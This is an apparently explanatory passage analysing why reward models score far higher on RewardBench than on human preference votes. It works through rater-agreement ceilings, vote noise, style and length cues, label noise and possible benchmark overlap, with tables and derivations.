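Evidence also suggests that RewardBench scores reflect more than a close fit to one test. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared 24 models' RewardBench scores with their results on other tests. RewardBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on labelled questions about safety, morality and ethics. Part of this correlation arises because the models ranged from very weak to very strong.

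The correlation was lower for social bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez had the models choose between a continuation of a text that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. RewardBench scores correlated positively with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but negatively with avoiding those about gender (−0.37). In another test, which used sentences that differed only in a pronoun, the size of a model's gender bias had almost no correlation with its RewardBench score (−0.09).

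The same doubts apply to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers have not released its training data. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang tested the series on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs of right and wrong answers. The prompts include an instruction to finish by repeating the letter of the answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed this instruction and the repeated letters, a change that should not affect which answer is right.

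The experimental version that agrees with 79.8% of the PPE votes fell from 80.5% to 66.9% on these questions. The other four Skywork models Wang tested fell by 4.6 to 5.9 points. Wang considers the larger drop a sign, but not proof, of overfitting to JudgeBench's format, possibly because of an overlap with the training data. There are only 154 pairs, so the drop amounts to 21 of them. The standard version, which agrees with 77.3% of the PPE votes, lost 4.6 points, no more than the older models. The test therefore gives a specific reason to distrust the experimental version's scores, but not the standard version's.

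## Fourth explanation: human votes are noisy and divided

Suppose 100 people read the two goldfish poems and 60 of them prefer the rhyming couplets. A reward model that picks the couplets will match a randomly chosen voter only 60% of the time, and picking the other poem would do worse. PPE has one vote per pair, so a reward model can lose accuracy whenever the voter had a preference most people don't share, missed an error or clicked without reading.

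Frick and colleagues write that they used 16,038 votes partly to reduce the effect of noise in individual labels. That many votes makes a reward model's average accuracy precise to within about 0.7 points, but noisy votes lower the average by the same amount however many pairs there are.

If the votes are noisy enough, 64% could be close to the best possible score. Lambert and colleagues wrote that disagreement between raters limited accuracy to 60 to 70% on the test sets developers used before RewardBench, which were held-out parts of human-labelled datasets such as HH-RLHF. Malik and colleagues chose checkable answers for RewardBench 2 partly because preferences are subjective. If PPE had the same ceiling as the older sets, INF-ORM's 95.1% on RewardBench would be the better measure of its ability.

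### The accuracy ceiling

Let p be the share of people who prefer the more popular answer in a pair, so that p lies between 50% and 100%. The best possible reward model always picks the popular answer, and it matches a single vote with probability p. Two randomly chosen people agree if both pick the popular answer or both pick the other one:

agreement on the pair = p² + (1 − p)²

The accuracy ceiling, c, is the average of p over all pairs. The inter-rater agreement, a, is the average of the second quantity. Researchers can measure a by asking two people to judge the same pairs, and the value of a limits what c can be.

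The lower limit comes from subtracting agreement from p, which leaves (2p − 1)(1 − p). Neither factor is ever negative, so c is at least a. For the upper limit, rewrite the agreement on a pair as (1 + (2p − 1)²)/2. The average of a set of squares is at least the square of their average, so (2c − 1)² is at most 2a − 1. Together,

a ≤ c ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

When two people agree on 73% of pairs, the ceiling is between 73% and 84%. It is 84% if people split 84 to 16 on every pair, and 73% if they are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives a related upper bound on rater accuracy. For many raters, this bound is roughly the square root of their agreement, which would be 85% here, slightly looser than the 84% from the formula for two-way choices.

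For HH-RLHF, *Aligning to Illusions* cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators, which puts the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy between 63 and 76%. The "60 to 70%" in the RewardBench paper looks like the agreement rate itself, which is only the ceiling's lowest possible value. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) also treats agreement between annotators as an approximate upper bound on a classifier's performance. But a good model can match the labels more often than a second annotator does, because it can learn what most people choose, while the second annotator makes mistakes and has some minority tastes. The best reward model in the RewardBench paper averaged 75.3% on four older test sets, though some of the four may be easier than HH-RLHF.

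### How noisy the votes would have to be

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scores 94.3% on RewardBench and 63.6% on the PPE votes. Suppose that it picks the popular answer in 94.3% of PPE pairs too, and that noise alone accounts for the lower score by reversing a share f of the votes. Then

0.943 × (1 − f) + 0.057 × f = 0.636

and f is about 35%. If careless clicking were the only source of noise, 69% of the voters would have had to choose at random, since half of all random clicks land on the popular answer anyway.

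If every pair carried the same 35% risk of a wrong vote, two voters would agree only 55% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). Uneven noise could raise that figure to at most 65%, if voters split evenly on 69% of the pairs and agreed completely on the rest. So if noise were the only cause, two voters would agree between 55% and 65% of the time, and no model could match more than 65% of the votes, but GPT-4o matched 67.7% of the same votes.

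Random noise can't change the order of the models. It shrinks the difference between two reward models by the factor 1 − 2f, so a five-point lead becomes three points when f is 20%. Like difficulty, noise therefore can't explain why INF-ORM beats GPT-4o on RewardBench but loses to it on the human votes. It also can't explain ArmoRM's drop on the half of PPE with checkable answers, because that half doesn't use human votes.

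### How often people agree

PPE has no second vote to measure agreement with, so the table uses other datasets. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports agreement among the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the same kind of figure for summaries of Reddit posts. The reward-model benchmark *RMB* (2024) has separate figures for helpfulness and harmlessness. *VisionArena* (2024) adapts the Arena format to conversations about images, and *BigCodeArena* (2025) adapts it to programs that people can run before they choose. The last column applies the formula above, and all figures are percentages.

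| Source | Raters and task | Agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | labellers, summaries | 72 | 72–83 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | labellers whose choices trained the model | 72.6 | 73–84 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | other labellers | 77.3 | 77–87 |
| *RMB* | students, helpfulness | 70 | 70–82 |
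| *RMB* | students, harmlessness | 86 | 86–92 |
| *VisionArena* | doctoral students, image chats | 77 | 77–87 |
| *BigCodeArena* | experienced programmers | 83.2 | 83–91 |

Every figure is above the 65% that noise alone would allow. But most of these people had instructions, pay or expertise that Arena's visitors lack. For example, the students in *RMB* received a list of key features to look for in each answer.

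*HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, reported lower agreement. Four paid annotators judged each pair. Agreement between each person's choice and those of the other three averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across types of task. An automatic method using GPT-4 Turbo reached 67.4%, so it predicted people's choices about as well as other people did.

Two studies compare Arena-style votes with expert judgments. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), graduate students relabelled 160 Arena comparisons and spent three to five minutes checking the facts in each. Voters agreed with individual experts on 73 to 83% of pairs, and experts agreed with each other on 79 to 90%. The paper attributes most disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer, and most of the extra disagreement between voters and experts to factual errors that the voters missed.

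We can infer little about PPE from these percentages, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote one answer in every pair and a much weaker model wrote the other. When the weaker model was Llama 2 13B, voters chose GPT-4 Turbo's answer 81.2% of the time and the first expert chose it 89.4% of the time. If both had chosen independently at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 75% of pairs, but they agreed on 72.8%. The second expert agreed with voters on 77.8% of pairs, compared with 73% expected by chance, but much of that agreement still reflects the difference between the models.

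*VisionArena* is a better guide because it samples equally from every pairing of models. Without ties, users agreed with experts 72% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. An extension of the ceiling calculation to two groups of raters implies that two users would agree on at least 68% of pairs:

½ × (1 + (2 × 0.72 − 1)² / (2 × 0.77 − 1)) = 0.68

This is only slightly above the 55 to 65% agreement at which noise alone could explain the gap, and it comes from 100 conversations about images. With ties included, agreement fell to 56% between users and experts and to 59% among experts. Many comparisons are evidently close, and PPE drops only those that the voter declared a tie.

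Agreement can fall into the 50s when the alternatives are equally good. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports a test in which 15 people compared each pair of clips from four commercial speech generators, none of which was better overall. When the listeners were split at random into two groups, the groups' majorities agreed only 53% of the time. On another dataset, with more obvious flaws in the audio, they agreed 81% of the time. PPE's models range from Starling-LM-7B to GPT-4o, so its pairs are probably not as close in quality as the commercial speech clips.

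*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-made graphic designs, shows how easily researchers can overestimate the ceiling. Five designers judged each pair, and the paper sets the ceiling at 74.1%, the average share of designers who sided with the majority. But each designer's vote helps decide the majority, so even random votes would average 69% on this measure. A second estimate, 76.7%, assumes perfect accuracy where at least four designers agreed and random guessing where they split three to two. Together, the two figures imply that two designers agreed on only about 58% of pairs, which puts the ceiling between 58% and 69%.

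### Careless voters

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) notes that open platforms offer visitors no explicit reward for voting carefully. It also warns that a careless vote often looks exactly like an honest vote between two answers that are hard to tell apart.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, try to separate careful users from careless ones with a model in which each user has an attentiveness score η between 0 and 1. If a share q of all people would prefer answer A, then

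P(user votes for A) = ½ + η × (q − ½)

When 80% of people would prefer A, a fully attentive user (η = 1) votes for it with probability 80%, a user with η = 0.5 with probability 65%, and a user with η = 0 with probability 50%. To estimate η, Cai and Li pair an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model. Attentive users tend to choose the stronger model's answer, while careless users choose each about equally often. Developers can then discard the careless users' votes.

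The method needs several votes from each user, but PPE's voters cast fewer than three on average. It also needs outside information about how often the stronger model should win, because a careful user who prefers the stronger model 60% of the time produces the same votes as a user with η of 0.2 who sees answers that everyone else would rank the same way.

More votes on the same pair would average out carelessness, because A still gets more than half of the expected votes whenever η is above zero. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers did so 77% of the time. If the labellers' disagreement is spread evenly over the pairs, the calculation predicts a rise to about 78%. If it comes only from pairs that split labellers 50/50, the majority is as random as a single vote, and agreement does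 not rise. The observed 77% suggests that the ceiling for these summaries is near the top of its range, around 80%.

Some of that disagreement came from things people had missed or weighed too quickly. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65 to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can reveal an overlooked error, but it can also lead one person to defer to another.

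A choice-blindness experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* gives more reason to doubt quick choices. Choice blindness is failing to notice that one's choice has been swapped for the alternative. Fifty people each judged 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. Four times, each person then saw the answer they had rejected labeled as their choice and had to explain why they had picked it. In 91% of these trials, they did not object. One person had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the person praised it for "specific and accurate information".

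The experiment tests what people notice after choosing, and participants saw only one answer at that point, so they could not compare the two again. A person may choose carefully and forget the wording a moment later. The study's agreement rate is more relevant to the ceiling. Participants matched the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, almost as low as the 55% needed for noise to be the only explanation.

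HH-RLHF may be unusually noisy, however. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) report in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that its paired answers are much more alike than those in UltraFeedback. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge every HH-RLHF pair four times and found pairs with identical answers, pairs with an empty answer, and pairs on which GPT-4 split two to two. After they removed these and corrected labels that GPT-4 rejected, the best reward model scored 80.2% on the mixed test set. The cleaned labels are partly GPT-4's choices, so that score doesn't show how well the model would match careful people.

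### Voters who want different things

Repeated judgments can separate real differences between people from momentary slips. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that if different people disagree on a pair more often than one person contradicts their own earlier choice, the gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement. For example, if two people disagree 35% of the time and one person changes their own choice 20% of the time, the remaining 15 points come from people who consistently want different things. Neither rate can be calculated from PPE because it has only one vote per pair.

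When researchers collect repeated judgments, people usually agree with themselves more than with one another. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* found this in all but one of its datasets, and the exception contained many poor-quality labels. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, reports that experts' preferences stayed stable when they judged the same examples again.

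One comparison from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* split seven labellers four to three. The post was by a bride who dreaded shopping for wedding dresses without her mother and had trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentioned both worries but wrongly said that she doubted whether to try on dresses. The other accurately said that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law but left out most of the post. Labellers who read both carefully could still disagree about whether accuracy or coverage matters more.

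Reward models do worse on questions with more than one correct answer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how ten others would split on each of 150 pairs, then compared the estimates with a reward model's predicted probabilities. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer, such as the capital of France, and 0.57 for prompts with several, such as the best season. They then retrained the model to put a larger gap between the two responses' scores when a language model's simulated votes were nearly unanimous. This raised the correlation for prompts with several correct answers to 0.63 and left the other unchanged. The size of the difference between the two kinds of prompt is uncertain, because only 44 prompts had a single answer and the study had no actual votes from a wider population.

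Personalised answers are even harder to judge, since the raters may not share the user's tastes. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had three people compare generic answers with answers adapted to facts about a user. The raters' scores correlated at only 0.325 with one another, and reward models trained on those scores predicted them about equally well, with a correlation of about 0.3.

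As with accuracy, a model can agree with raters more closely than they agree with each other. A model that captured everything the raters had in common would correlate at about √0.325, or 0.57, with a single rater's scores, and more closely with their average. Disagreement between raters explains part of the low correlation, but a much better model is still possible.

More votes would show that 60% of people prefer the couplets, and a benchmark could then count the couplets as the right choice, but the other 40% would still disagree. A reward model that gives each answer a single score must disagree with one group or the other, unless it also receives information about who is asking. How much this matters depends on the population. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%.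 The small drop suggests that the two groups of labellers mostly wanted the same things, though OpenAI had screened them and given them the same instructions.

### Tastes that voters share

If most voters prefer long or well-formatted answers, they agree with one another more often, which raises the ceiling. This preference is often called noise as well, although random noise lowers agreement. Collecting more votes would only measure the preference more precisely.

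Arena tries to correct its chat model rankings for such preferences with a method called style control. It adds differences in length and formatting, such as the number of headings and lists, to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that model A beats model B then depends on both the models' strengths and the style of their responses, but the ranking uses only the strengths. Style control doesn't change the individual votes, so PPE's labels still reflect the preference for style.

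Statistical adjustment can't establish whether labellers are wrong to prefer longer summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers' ratings averaged 6.23 out of 7 for the first three sentences of a news article and 5.54 for the site's own highlights. The opening sentences were also about 50% longer. Adjusting for length lowered their score to 5.68, so length accounts for about four-fifths of their advantage. But longer summaries also covered more of the article, which is a reason to prefer them. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the highlights omitted a key point, and in 10 they contained information not in the article.

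A shared taste for flattery would be more worrying, because voters may enjoy agreement that does them no good. However, people showed no clear preference for flattery in the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

Shared tastes can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies rising standards among Arena's voters, who can also declare both answers bad. If voters in 2026 penalise faults that voters in 2024 accepted, a reward model that matches current taste may lose accuracy on PPE's older votes. But a higher standard applied equally to both answers would not change which one wins.

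### Noise in the training labels

Label noise lowers a reward model's measured accuracy more when it is in the test set than when it is in the training data. Randomly reversing 30% of the labels in a test set would lower a reward model's score from 94.3% to 67.7%. Shen and colleagues instead reversed 30% of the training labels in four preference datasets, using four base models. The resulting reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy, and most kept more than 90%.

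This follows from the Bradley-Terry model. If 90% of people prefer answer A, the best-fitting score lead for A is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Reversing 30% of the labels reduces A's share to 66% and its best-fitting lead to 0.66. A still scores higher, so accuracy is unaffected. Shen and colleagues observed this loss of confidence, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50% but not crossing it. On UltraFeedback, the predicted probabilities then matched the model's actual accuracy more closely, because the original model had been overconfident.

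Careless labelling of the training data is a poor explanation for low agreement with people. A reward model can learn what the majority prefers even from quite noisy labels, if there are enough of them and the errors are random. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, discarding labels that labellers were unsure of made the reward model less accurate, and removing the labellers who agreed least with others did not help.

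Labeling errors do more damage when they are concentrated on close pairs. When *Aligning to Illusions* reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs that the reward model scored closest together, the model lost nearly everything it had learned. Reversing the 30% scored furthest apart left most of it intact. This test is harsher than real carelessness because it mislabels every close pair, while a person guessing at random would get half of them right.

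The same study shows that accuracy is a poor indicator of noise in the training data. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The researchers then used each reward model for best-of-N selection from up to 64 answers and graded the selected answers with the model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of selection shrank as label noise increased and vanished at 50%, when the labels contained no information. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its own selections higher scores as N grew. Noise also made the models depend more on answer length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

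## How much of the gap each explanation accounts for

Every explanation predicts lower scores on human votes than on RewardBench, so the drop alone can't distinguish between them. The ranking of the models is more informative. Noisy votes and harder pairs, in their simple forms, leave it unchanged, but different tastes, surface cues and adaptation to a benchmark can change it because they affect some models more than others. The table lists surface cues and benchmark adaptation separately because they lead to different formulas.

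| Explanation | Predicted agreement with the votes | Can two models swap places? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy votes | A(1 − f) + (1 − A)f | no |
| Harder pairs | Φ(k × Φ⁻¹(A)) | no |
| Different tastes | ac + (1 − a)(1 − c) | yes, if a differs |
| Surface cues | wΦ((d + b)/s) + (1 − w)Φ((d − b)/s) | yes, if b differs |
| Benchmark adaptation | A − g | yes, if g differs |

In the first two rows, A is the model's accuracy on RewardBench, f is the share of votes that noise reverses, and k is the factor by which the quality gap shrinks. Both formulas rise with A as long as f is below 50%, so the model with the higher A still ranks higher.

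The other formulas each include a term that depends on the reward model. Suppose one reward model matches its judge on 95% of pairs, and that judge agrees with people on 68%. A second model matches a different judge on only 85% of pairs, but that judge agrees with people on 75%. The second model then agrees with people on 67.5% of pairs and the first on 66.2%, even though the first matches its judge more often. In the formula for cues, w is the share of pairs in which the better answer also has the cue. A model with d/s and b/s both equal to 1 scores 93% when w is 0.9 and 74% when w is 0.5. A model that ignores the cue and has a d/s of 1.2 scores 88% at both values of w. In the last row, g is the part of a RewardBench score that comes from fitting that benchmark and is lost elsewhere.

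### INF-ORM against GPT-4o

INF-ORM scores higher than GPT-4o on RewardBench (95.1% to 86.7%) but lower on the PPE votes (64.2% to 67.7%). The simple versions of the noise and difficulty explanations can't account for this reversal, but they can still explain much of the drop in scores.

If noise caused GPT-4o's entire 19-point fall, it would have to reverse 26% of the votes, and the same noise would lower INF-ORM's score to 71.8%. If harder pairs caused the fall instead, the quality gap between paired responses would have to shrink to 41% of its original size, and INF-ORM would score 75.3%. INF-ORM actually scores 8 to 11 points below these predictions. By this estimate, noise and difficulty account for 20 to 23 of the 31 points it loses, and something else accounts for the rest. The same calculation based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaves 9 to 13 points unexplained.

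GPT-4o's fall is an imperfect measure of how much noise and difficulty matter. Part of the fall comes from GPT-4o's own differences from people, which makes noise and difficulty look more important than they are. Any taste GPT-4o shares with the voters makes them look less important.

Chance can't explain the reversal. Frick and colleagues exclude ties from the accuracy figures and don't report how many there were. But their scores fit totals of 350 non-tied votes for 568 German prompts, 218 for 338 Korean prompts and 217 for 321 Japanese prompts, suggesting that a little over a third of votes were ties. If that share holds across all votes, about 10,000 remain, and the standard error of a score near 65% is about half a point. The standard error of the difference between two models is at most 0.7 points, a fifth of GPT-4o's lead.

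A different mix of subjects could also reorder the models, because INF-ORM might be better at the subjects that RewardBench contains. Frick and colleagues did not test INF-ORM, but they tested Skywork's first 8-billion-parameter model, which also beats GPT-4o on RewardBench (92.5% to 86.7%). On the votes, GPT-4o leads the Skywork model by 5 to 12 points on hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction-following, coding and mathematics. It also leads on English prompts and on all other languages combined, so reweighting these groups would not put the Skywork model ahead. Safety could be an exception, since PPE excludes harmful conversations. But safety is a quarter of the RewardBench average, so INF-ORM would have to be about 34 points ahead on safety for that alone to produce its 8.4-point lead.

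The reversal also occurs on benchmarks that aren't built from human votes. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o beats INF-ORM on the half of PPE with checkable answers (67.1% to 64.4%) and on RMB, where people verified labels from GPT-4 (73.8% to 70.5%). Different tastes can't fully explain the reversal, because it also appears when a program decides which answer is right. Adaptation to RewardBench isn't a full explanation either, because INF-ORM also leads on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

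This pair of models is not unusual. Across the 24 older Bradley-Terry reward models in Liu and colleagues' results, the rank correlation between RewardBench scores and agreement with the votes is 0.16. The correlation is 0.28 without QRM-Gemma-2-27B, whose low scores may come from an error in running it. Starling-RM-34B has the lowest RewardBench score of the 24 but the sixth-highest agreement with the votes.

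### The same recipe with different data

Those 24 models differ in size, base model and training method. Liu and colleagues removed most of these differences by training a separate reward model on each popular public preference dataset with the same recipe. The table shows scores, in percent, for five of these datasets. Magpie-Air is a synthetic dataset from the same family as Magpie Ultra.

| Training data | Labels from | RewardBench | PPE votes | Difference |
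|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Air | models | 87.8 | 61.7 | 26.1 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 85.0 | 64.4 | 20.6 |
| HelpSteer3 | people | 87.2 | 65.5 | 21.7 |
| Arena votes (55k set) | Arena visitors | 75.0 | 67.1 | 7.9 |
| Arena votes (100k set) | Arena visitors | 74.5 | 69.4 | 5.1 |

Replacing Magpie-Air with the larger set of Arena votes reduces the gap from 26 points to 5. Most of that reduction comes from a 13-point drop in the RewardBench score, and less than 8 points come from better agreement with the votes, so a small gap doesn't show that a reward model is good.

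Whether the labels come from humans seems to matter little here. HelpSteer3 beats UltraFeedback by only 1.1 points on the votes, while the larger Arena set beats HelpSteer3 by 3.9. Training on votes from the same kind of voter, judging the same kind of pair, helps more. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, and PPE may include some of the public Arena votes.

Arena's voters could pass on a preference for longer answers. Frick and colleagues report that when the shorter answer won, GPT-4o agrees with 52.7% of votes, compared with 54.7% for Skywork's first 8-billion-parameter model and 56.8% for ArmoRM. GPT-4o's lead over both models on the full set must therefore come from the remaining pairs, in most of which the longer answer won. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward does worse overall than always picking the longer answer, but it comes first on the pairs where the shorter answer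 won, with 62.7%. Changing how often the longer answer wins is enough to reorder the models, even with the same website and the same voters.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 was built

If noisy votes put the ceiling near 64%, no reward model could do much better. Skywork-Reward-V2 tests this prediction, although its training data makes the result harder to interpret.

Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and improved the labels in two stages. Language models first described each pair in the early pool by the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators then checked a small share of the labels. They had to look up facts with a search engine and have code run before judging it, and they could consult language models but not leave the decision to them.

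The team trained the reward model on labels from language models and tested it against labels from people. Wherever the reward model's predictions differed from the human labels or had low confidence, the team retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the pool. They gave several language models comparable examples with human labels and had them label these pairs. The team repeated this process eight times and accumulated about a million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents per label.

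The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model only on human-verified labels. They kept a pair if its original label matched this model's choice and also matched either the LLM judges or the best reward model from the first stage. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of the labels that the team reversed because they conflicted with the filter.

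### What its scores imply about the ceiling

The 8-billion-parameter versions agree with 70.6% (Qwen3), 77.3% (Llama) and 79.8% (experimental Llama) of the PPE votes. Unless the highest score is partly luck, the ceiling on agreement must be at least 79.8%, which limits how much of the gap noise can explain.

If the ceiling were 77.3%, noise would reverse 22.7% of the votes. A model that picked the popular answer in 95.1% of pairs would then match 74.6% of the votes, 10 points more than INF-ORM. With the more cautious ceiling of 70.6%, it would match 68.6%, 4 points more than INF-ORM.

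These limits hold only if the model hasn't learned the test votes. Liu and colleagues removed any training pair that shared 13 consecutive words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt. This check can't catch prompts shorter than that, but a later check looked for shared runs as short as five and also covered the answers. A language model reviewed the new matches and found no real overlap.

Other Arena votes may still be in the training data. Liu and colleagues do not name all their sources, but most came from Hugging Face, which also hosts the two public Arena sets in the table above. Training on other votes from the same visitors would not invalidate the limit on noise, because a model can learn from some votes to predict others only if votes are predictable. But it would weaken the scores as evidence that better labels alone bring a reward model closer to people in general.

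Liu and colleagues' panel of LLM judges provides another check. It combined the verdicts of all the language models that had helped with labelling and agreed with 75.7% of the votes, compared with 68.6% for Frick and colleagues' panel in 2024. The new panel was not trained on Skywork's collection, although its members' developers may have used public Arena votes. If 75.7% were the ceiling, noise would lower INF-ORM's score only to 73.2%, 9 points above its actual score.

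### What the human labels contributed

Liu and colleagues also repeated the eight rounds without human labels. The table gives average percentage scores across six benchmarks for an early version of the data. "Corrected" means the training set also includes rejected pairs with their labels reversed.

| Training data after eight rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| original labels, unfiltered | 72.2 |
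| filtered without human labels | 74.2 |
| filtered without human labels, corrected | 74.5 |
| filtered with human labels | 79.0 |
| filtered with human labels, corrected | 83.0 |

Human labels added 5 to 9 points, but only one of the six benchmarks consists of human votes. Most of the others test correctness or use labels that a model helped to make. The gain therefore looks like a general effect of better labels rather than a correction of taste in particular. The result was similar in the Chinese-language CHEEMS experiment, where better labels helped on every test.

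When annotators judged quickly, seeing only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average score from 71.0% to 71.4%. The score rose to 72.1% when they also had written descriptions of each pair, and to 74.2% when they could also use search engines and language models. The annotators worked on three different sets of pairs, whose scores differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance.

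One comparison does suggest that language models and people have different tastes. Liu and colleagues had the same human-verified pairs relabelled in several ways. On pairs with an objective answer, language models alone matched the verified labels 75% of the time, and people without LLM tools matched them 81% of the time. On subjective pairs, the figures were 63% and 76%, so the language models' disadvantage was about twice as large where the choice depended on taste. Language models that also received human guidance and similar human-labelled examples reached 93% on objective pairs and 84% on subjective ones, better than people without LLM tools on both.

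### A reward model built at Arena

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks chat models by combining test questions with reward-model scores. To check the scores, the paper compares two reward models with human votes on Arena prompts, leaving out ties. One is a proprietary model that Arena built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and more than five million human preference pairs. The other is Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often, in percent, each reward model picked the response that the human voter preferred.

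| Prompts | Pairs | Arena's model | Skywork's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9 | 57.3 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5 | 70.8 |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5 | 65.5 |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2 | 59.6 |

Across all 891 pairs, Arena's model is right 75% of the time and Skywork's 62%. On everyday requests, the difference is almost 15 points, much larger than the margins of error of four to five points.

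Noisy votes can't explain why Arena's reward model does so much better than Skywork's on identical pairs. Li and colleagues used each model's scores to rank 18 chat models and compared the rankings with Arena's public leaderboards. The rank correlations were 0.85 to 0.87 for Arena's model and 0.25 to 0.54 for Skywork's. Random mistakes would largely cancel out in a ranking based on hundreds of prompts, so many of the Skywork model's errors must favour particular chat models.

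Arena's model probably learned from votes much like the ones in this test. Li and colleagues do not state where the five million pairs came from, but Arena collects such votes from its own visitors. They describe the test votes as held out from the training data. The result is therefore good evidence that Arena votes are predictable, but weaker evidence that the model would agree with other people. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because Arena's model is four times as large.

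Skywork's model may also have learned from public Arena votes, yet it scores 9 points lower here than on PPE. Newer chat models may write answers that are harder to tell apart, and voters' tastes may have changed. Overlap between the model's training data and PPE would also produce this difference.

### An experiment that would divide the gap

A cleaner answer requires changing the pairs and the labels separately. For one set of prompts, researchers would create both constructed and natural pairs, then have people and an LLM judge label all of them. Testing the same reward models on all four combinations would give results like these, which are made up:

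| | Model labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed pairs | 95% | 90% |
| Natural pairs | 78% | 64% |

The full drop, from 95% to 64%, is 31 points. Changing the pairs first lowers agreement by 17 points, and then changing the labels lowers it by another 14. In the opposite order, changing the labels lowers it by 5 points and changing the pairs by 26. Both splits are correct, and they differ because the choice of labeller matters more when the answers are close. Averaging the two orders attributes 21.5 points to the pairs and 9.5 to the labels.

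Several votes per pair would separate noise from lasting differences in taste. Prompts written after the reward models were trained would rule out direct overlap with the benchmark.

Existing studies cover the four cells, but they use different prompts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* rewrites answers to construct pairs with both kinds of label, but each pair isolates a single feature. RMGAP has constructed pairs without human votes. PPE and HelpSteer3 contain natural pairs with human labels. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* adds a language model's verdicts to natural Arena pairs, but uses them as training data rather than to test reward models.

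RMB comes closest to a test on natural pairs with model labels, because GPT-4 scored the answers and people only verified the results. Its overall score combines pairwise accuracy with a harder best-of-N test, and Liu and colleagues report the best-of-N score separately. If the two parts count equally, pairwise accuracy is twice the overall score, minus the best-of-N score. The middle column uses this estimate, and all figures are percentages.

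| Model | RewardBench | RMB pairs (estimate) | PPE votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 77.3 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 81.5 | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 86.2 | 70.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 90.3 | 77.3 |

The two older reward models drop 17 to 19 points from RewardBench to RMB, neither of which uses single human votes. The other three drop only 5 to 8. All five drop another 12 to 16 points from RMB to the PPE votes.

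On these figures, more than half of the older models' gap comes from easy pairs, learned cues or adaptation to RewardBench. The rest comes from noisy votes, different tastes and any other differences between RMB and PPE. This split is a rough estimate because the three benchmarks use different prompts, RMB also tests harmlessness, and GPT-4o may benefit from labels that a related model made.

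## Whether agreement with people makes a better reward model

Low agreement with people matters only if it makes a reward model worse at its job, and researchers disagree about what that job is. Wen and colleagues think a reward model exists to capture human preferences, so people should supply the labels that test it. Malik and colleagues prefer to test with questions that have checkable answers rather than with votes, which depend on taste. Frick and colleagues treat both kinds of test as substitutes for the more expensive test of training a language model with the reward model and measuring how good the language model becomes.

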